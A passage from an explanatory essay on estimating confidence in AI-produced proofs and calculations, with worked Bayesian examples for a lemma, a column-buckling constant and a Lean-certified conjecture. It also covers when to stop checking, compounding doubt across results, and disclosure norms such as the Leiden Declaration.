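2. Turn the share of those results that are correct into starting odds.
3. Multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio of each independent check.
4. Count checks that miss the same errors as a single check.
5. Compare the remaining doubt with the cost of a mistake, then use the result or check further.

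If two comparison classes seem equally suitable, it is best to run the calculation with both. The class also determines which checks the starting odds already include. Someone who starts from the record of a company's released results shouldn't multiply again for the company's own review, because that record already reflects it.

Overlap between checks is easy to miss. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI agents for research in economic theory, warns that a flawed lemma would get through if the agent proposing a claim and the agent attacking it both believed the lemma, and that a false claim would get through if it happened to hold for the one set of random numbers used to test it. A reader who can't tell whether two checks overlap can ignore the weaker one and see whether the decision changes.

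Likelihood ratios from small tests also need caution. The checker in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* caught all ten invalid proofs in its test, which is compatible with a true catch rate anywhere from 72% to 100%. A pass would be conclusive at 100%, but at 72% it multiplies the odds that a proof is valid by only 2.6.

### A lemma for a paper

Suppose a mathematician needs a lemma and a leading model has supplied a proof. "Correct" here means that the lemma is true and the proof has no fatal error. The mathematician assumes the following:

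- Starting odds: 70% of such proofs are correct, as First Proof's third round suggests, so the odds are 7:3.
- AI review: the reviewer catches 62.3% of wrong proofs and rejects 5% of correct ones, so a pass has a ratio of 2.52.
- Small cases: half of the wrong proofs are for false lemmas, and small cases expose 60% of those. They can't expose a wrong proof of a true lemma, so they catch only 30% of wrong proofs overall, a ratio of 1.43.
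- Careful reading: it catches 80% of wrong proofs and rejects 5% of correct ones, a ratio of 4.75.

If the proof passes everything, the odds are

7/3 × 2.52 × 1.43 × 4.75 ≈ 40

or about 98%. The table also shows other starting points. Its last column assumes that the reading partly overlaps with the AI review and catches only 60% of the wrong proofs that are left.

| Starting confidence | After AI review and small cases | After reading | After reading, with overlap |
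|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 71% | 92% | 85% |
| 70% | 89% | 98% | 95% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

In every row, a proof that passes all the checks is probably correct. Whether the mathematician can be 99% sure depends on the starting estimate, and nobody knows enough to insist on a particular one. The reading provides more evidence than the other two checks combined, unless it overlaps heavily with the AI review.

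If the AI reviewer objects to a specific step, the mathematician should look at that step before doing any arithmetic.

### A constant for an engineering calculation

An engineer wants to know how much load a slender column can carry before it buckles. The base is clamped, and the top is hinged and can't move sideways. The load is

C × EI / L²

where E is the stiffness of the material, I depends on the shape of the cross-section and L is the length. A model says that C is 20.19.

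The engineer has tested the model on 40 similar problems and found two errors, a rate of 5%. At that rate, 950 of 1,000 such answers would be right and 50 wrong. Suppose 30 of the wrong ones contain a calculation error and 20 start from the wrong equation.

To recompute C, the engineer solves tan x = x in a second program. The smallest positive solution is about 4.4934, and its square is 20.19. Suppose this check catches 29 of the 30 slips. It catches none of the other errors, because the second program would solve the same wrong equation. That leaves 21 wrong answers, so the confidence is 97.8%.

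Limiting cases can expose a wrong equation. C is π², or 9.87, for a column hinged at both ends, and 4π², or 39.48, for one clamped at both ends. For a column clamped at one end and hinged at the other, C should fall between these values, and it does. The engineer can also replace the clamp with a spring and confirm that C falls to 9.87 as the spring weakens. If such tests expose 15 of the 20 wrong equations, six wrong answers remain and confidence rises to 99.4%.

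Recomputing C a third time would remove at most one of those six. Repeating a calculation does protect against random faults, though. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* quotes Hales's estimate that a 77-hour calculation of a table describing the symmetry structure E8 would incur about 40 random memory errors at typical hardware error rates. Mathematicians have since repeated the calculation about five times with identical results, which makes a random fault very unlikely but is only weak evidence that the method was right.

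With so few problems tested, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 16.5%. The engineer's checks leave 12% of errors undetected, so C is very probably right across that whole range, with a final confidence between 97.7% and 99.8%.

None of this shows the engineer whether the top of the real column can move sideways, so someone has to look at the column. If the top can move, C is only 2.47, about an eighth of the model's figure.

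### A famous conjecture with a certificate

Claims to have settled a famous conjecture usually deserve very low starting odds. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, mentions the steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that mathematicians receive by email. The same claim from a leading AI company deserves much higher odds, but how much higher is debatable.

Suppose the claim comes with Lean code that compiles, proves the formal statement and uses only the standard axioms. Every correct claim of this kind passes these checks. A wrong claim can pass if the formal statement means something else. Suppose this happens with one wrong claim in five when nobody has vetted the statement and its definitions. Once experts have vetted them and several kernels have accepted the proof, suppose that only one wrong claim in 100,000 gets through. (Both figures are guesses.)

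| Starting confidence | Statement not vetted | Statement vetted, several kernels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 50% | 83% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Confidence depends mostly on who is making the claim until someone vets the statement, after which the source matters much less. The next hour of checking is therefore better spent on the definitions than on running another kernel.

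### When to stop

Another check is worth doing if the loss it can be expected to prevent is greater than its cost:

chance the result is wrong × catch rate × loss if it is wrong > cost of the check

This ignores false alarms, which are usually cheap to clear up. Dividing by the catch rate and the loss gives the level of doubt above which the check pays for itself:

break-even doubt = cost of the check / (catch rate × loss)

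Suppose a fatal error in the lemma's proof would waste 30 days of work. A careful reading takes two days and catches 80% of wrong proofs, so it is worth doing if the chance that the proof is wrong exceeds 2/(0.8 × 30), or 8.3%. After the AI review and the small cases, a mathematician who was initially 70% confident in the proof still has 10.6% doubt and should read it, while one who was 90% confident has only 3% doubt and could stop.

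After the reading, the mathematician who started at 70% has 2.4% doubt. A second specialist would also need two days and might catch half of the remaining errors, so the break-even doubt is 13%. The mathematician's doubt is below that, so it makes sense to stop. But if a 300-day project depends on the lemma, the break-even doubt falls to 1.3%, and the mathematician should ask the specialist.

An AI review that takes an hour of the mathematician's time is worthwhile whenever their doubt is above about 0.7%, so there is rarely a good reason to skip it.

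The loss should include the harm an error would do to other people. If an author wastes only a month on a false lemma, ten readers may still waste a month each. However, a check is useless if no result would change what the reader does.

The same reasoning applies to a pile of candidate results. Suppose one in ten is valid and an expert needs two days to read each. Finding a valid one takes 20 days on average. Nie and colleagues tested a trained reviewer on First Proof solutions. If that reviewer filtered the candidates first, the expert would read about 4.6 for each valid one, which takes about nine days, but the filter would reject about 5% of the valid results.

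### Relying on many results at once

Small doubts add up. If someone relies on n independent results and each has probability p of being correct, then

chance that all are correct = pⁿ

If each result has a 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is 90% for ten results and 61% for fifty. To be 90% sure of all fifty, one would need 99.8% confidence in each.

The arithmetic is the same for human papers, since published theorems can be wrong too. It also applies to the steps within a proof.

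*Explosive Proofs of Mathematical Truths* (Viteri and DeDeo, 2020) argues that mathematicians can still be confident in long proofs because proofs are networks in which several lines of reasoning often support the same claim. If each step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a single chain of 200 steps has an 18% chance of containing an error. If there are instead two independent chains of 100 steps, and either is enough to prove the claim, the chance that both contain an error is only 0.9%.

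Viteri and DeDeo mapped 48 machine-aided proofs and four human texts as networks, then modelled how belief would spread through them. With a 1% error rate per step, the modelled confidence in the final theorem was at least 93% for every machine-aided proof and 94% for Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The figure for Spinoza's *Ethics*, a work of philosophy laid out like Euclid's *Elements*, was 91%. These figures describe how sure a reasoner would become, not how often such theorems are true, and Viteri and DeDeo acknowledge that their model can represent false beliefs just as well as true ones.

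Results that share a source aren't independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong answer. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* recounts how topologists built a "cosmology" of conjectures on the assumption that certain unusual manifolds exist in infinitely many dimensions. Victor Snaith published a book on the subject, warning in the preface that it might be about "things which do not exist". A few weeks later, in 2009, three mathematicians proved that no such manifolds exist in dimensions 254 and above.

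When several results depend on the same source, one can count the doubt about that source once. Suppose each of fifty results has 99% confidence, with half of the doubt coming from a lemma they all use and half from its own argument. The chance that all fifty are correct is then 0.995 for the lemma times 0.995⁵⁰ for the separate arguments, or about 77%. It makes sense to check the lemma first, because one check reduces the doubt about all fifty results.

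### The limit on very small risks

Mathematics often goes into claims that some disaster is extremely unlikely. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a claim gives the probability of the disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

In their example, a report puts the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of a catastrophe is also one in 1,000. The total risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

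An argument therefore can't by itself support a risk estimate much smaller than the chance that the argument is wrong. The estimate can be lower only if there are other reasons to think the disaster is unlikely, as there are in this example.

A safety analysis for a particle accelerator on Long Island put the risk of its producing a dangerous form of matter below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each had one chance in 10,000 of containing an error, the whole argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. The analysis did contain a flaw, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe a planet that had been destroyed. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out only after the accelerator had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower,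 so the original conclusion still held.

The column needs the same treatment. Suppose a design report puts the risk of collapse at one in a million, but there is a 0.6% chance that C is wrong, and a wrong C would lead to collapse one time in ten. The risk is then at least six in 10,000. The guess of one in 100,000 for the certificate could be too low for the same reason. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the reasoning behind it misses something, and one wrong claim in ten would then pass, the true figure is about one in 9,000. For a claim that starts at 0.1% confidence, this lowers the final confidence from 99% to 90%.

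According to Ord and colleagues, a second, independent argument reduces the doubt, so a risk can be small enough even though every argument might be flawed. If the report had another equally reliable argument, both would be flawed only one time in a million, and the total risk would fall to about two in a billion. For the column, a load test could serve as the second argument, since it doesn't depend on C.

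### Reporting the checks

Other people can apply this procedure only if authors tell them what they did. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) is the best-known attempt to set standards for this. A working group published it in June, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 3,000 people have signed it. It asks authors to include a section disclosing the tools they used, to give complete references and to provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate". Under the declaration, responsibility for correctness stays "exclusively with the human authors".

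Jim Portegies, who convened the group, explains in Vels (2026), *AI in math*, that reviewers used to rely on authors for accuracy, so they could concentrate on a paper's quality and relevance. Disclosure helps reviewers decide whether they can still rely on authors in this way.

These recommendations are too vague for judging trust. Boldt (2026), in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations*, complains that current norms don't require authors to give the prompts, the exact model version or the harness. OpenAI published the full two-page prompt for its proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous problem in graph theory, but not the model version. Boldt would also require formalization of results obtained with language models. He responds to the objection that this is unfair by arguing that these authors do less work than others and should face a higher burden of proof.

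Authors should report how many problems they tried and how many attempts they made, as well as the model version, because a reader can't choose a comparison class without knowing how the result was selected. Tao lists the number of attempts among the facts that announcements often leave out. Requiring formalization seems excessive for a short lemma that a specialist can check in an afternoon.

Other critics think the Declaration reserves too much for humans. Timothy Gowers attended the workshop that led to it but didn't sign. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he agrees with most of the Declaration's advice to individual mathematicians but doubts that credit and responsibility must always belong to humans. He asks what a human would be taking responsibility for if an AI system someday finds a problem, solves it and formalizes the proof. One answer is the formal statement, because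 somebody still has to vouch that it means what the announcement says.

In *The Leiden Declaration*, Bachman (2026) objects that the Declaration itself doesn't address verified proofs that no human can understand. His example was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis 10 billion lines long. Five months later, Alpöge released a proof of 17 million lines. Tao, who recommends the Declaration, would call such a proof incomplete until somebody can explain it. He suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. Someone who only needs to know that the theorem is true can rely on a vetted certificate without the talk. But Tao's test is a good one for a proof without a certificate, because preparing the talk requires reading the proof carefully.

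Some authors already report more than the Declaration asks. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* identifies the model that produced its proofs, states that the authors checked them by hand and that nobody has formally verified them, and links to the original AI output. Sienicki and Sienicki sort reviews into those a human wrote without AI, those a human wrote with its help, and those an AI system produced and a human then checked and adopted. They leave reviews with no disclosure unclassified, because a missing disclosure doesn't show that nobody used AI.

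For the lemma, a good disclosure might read: "GPT-6 Astra wrote this proof on its second attempt. An AI reviewer running a different model found no substantial error. The first author tested the lemma for n up to 12 and read the whole proof, but did not check the proof of the theorem cited in step 4. There is no formal version." It doesn't need to give an overall probability, because readers with different starting estimates, or more to lose, can work out their own.
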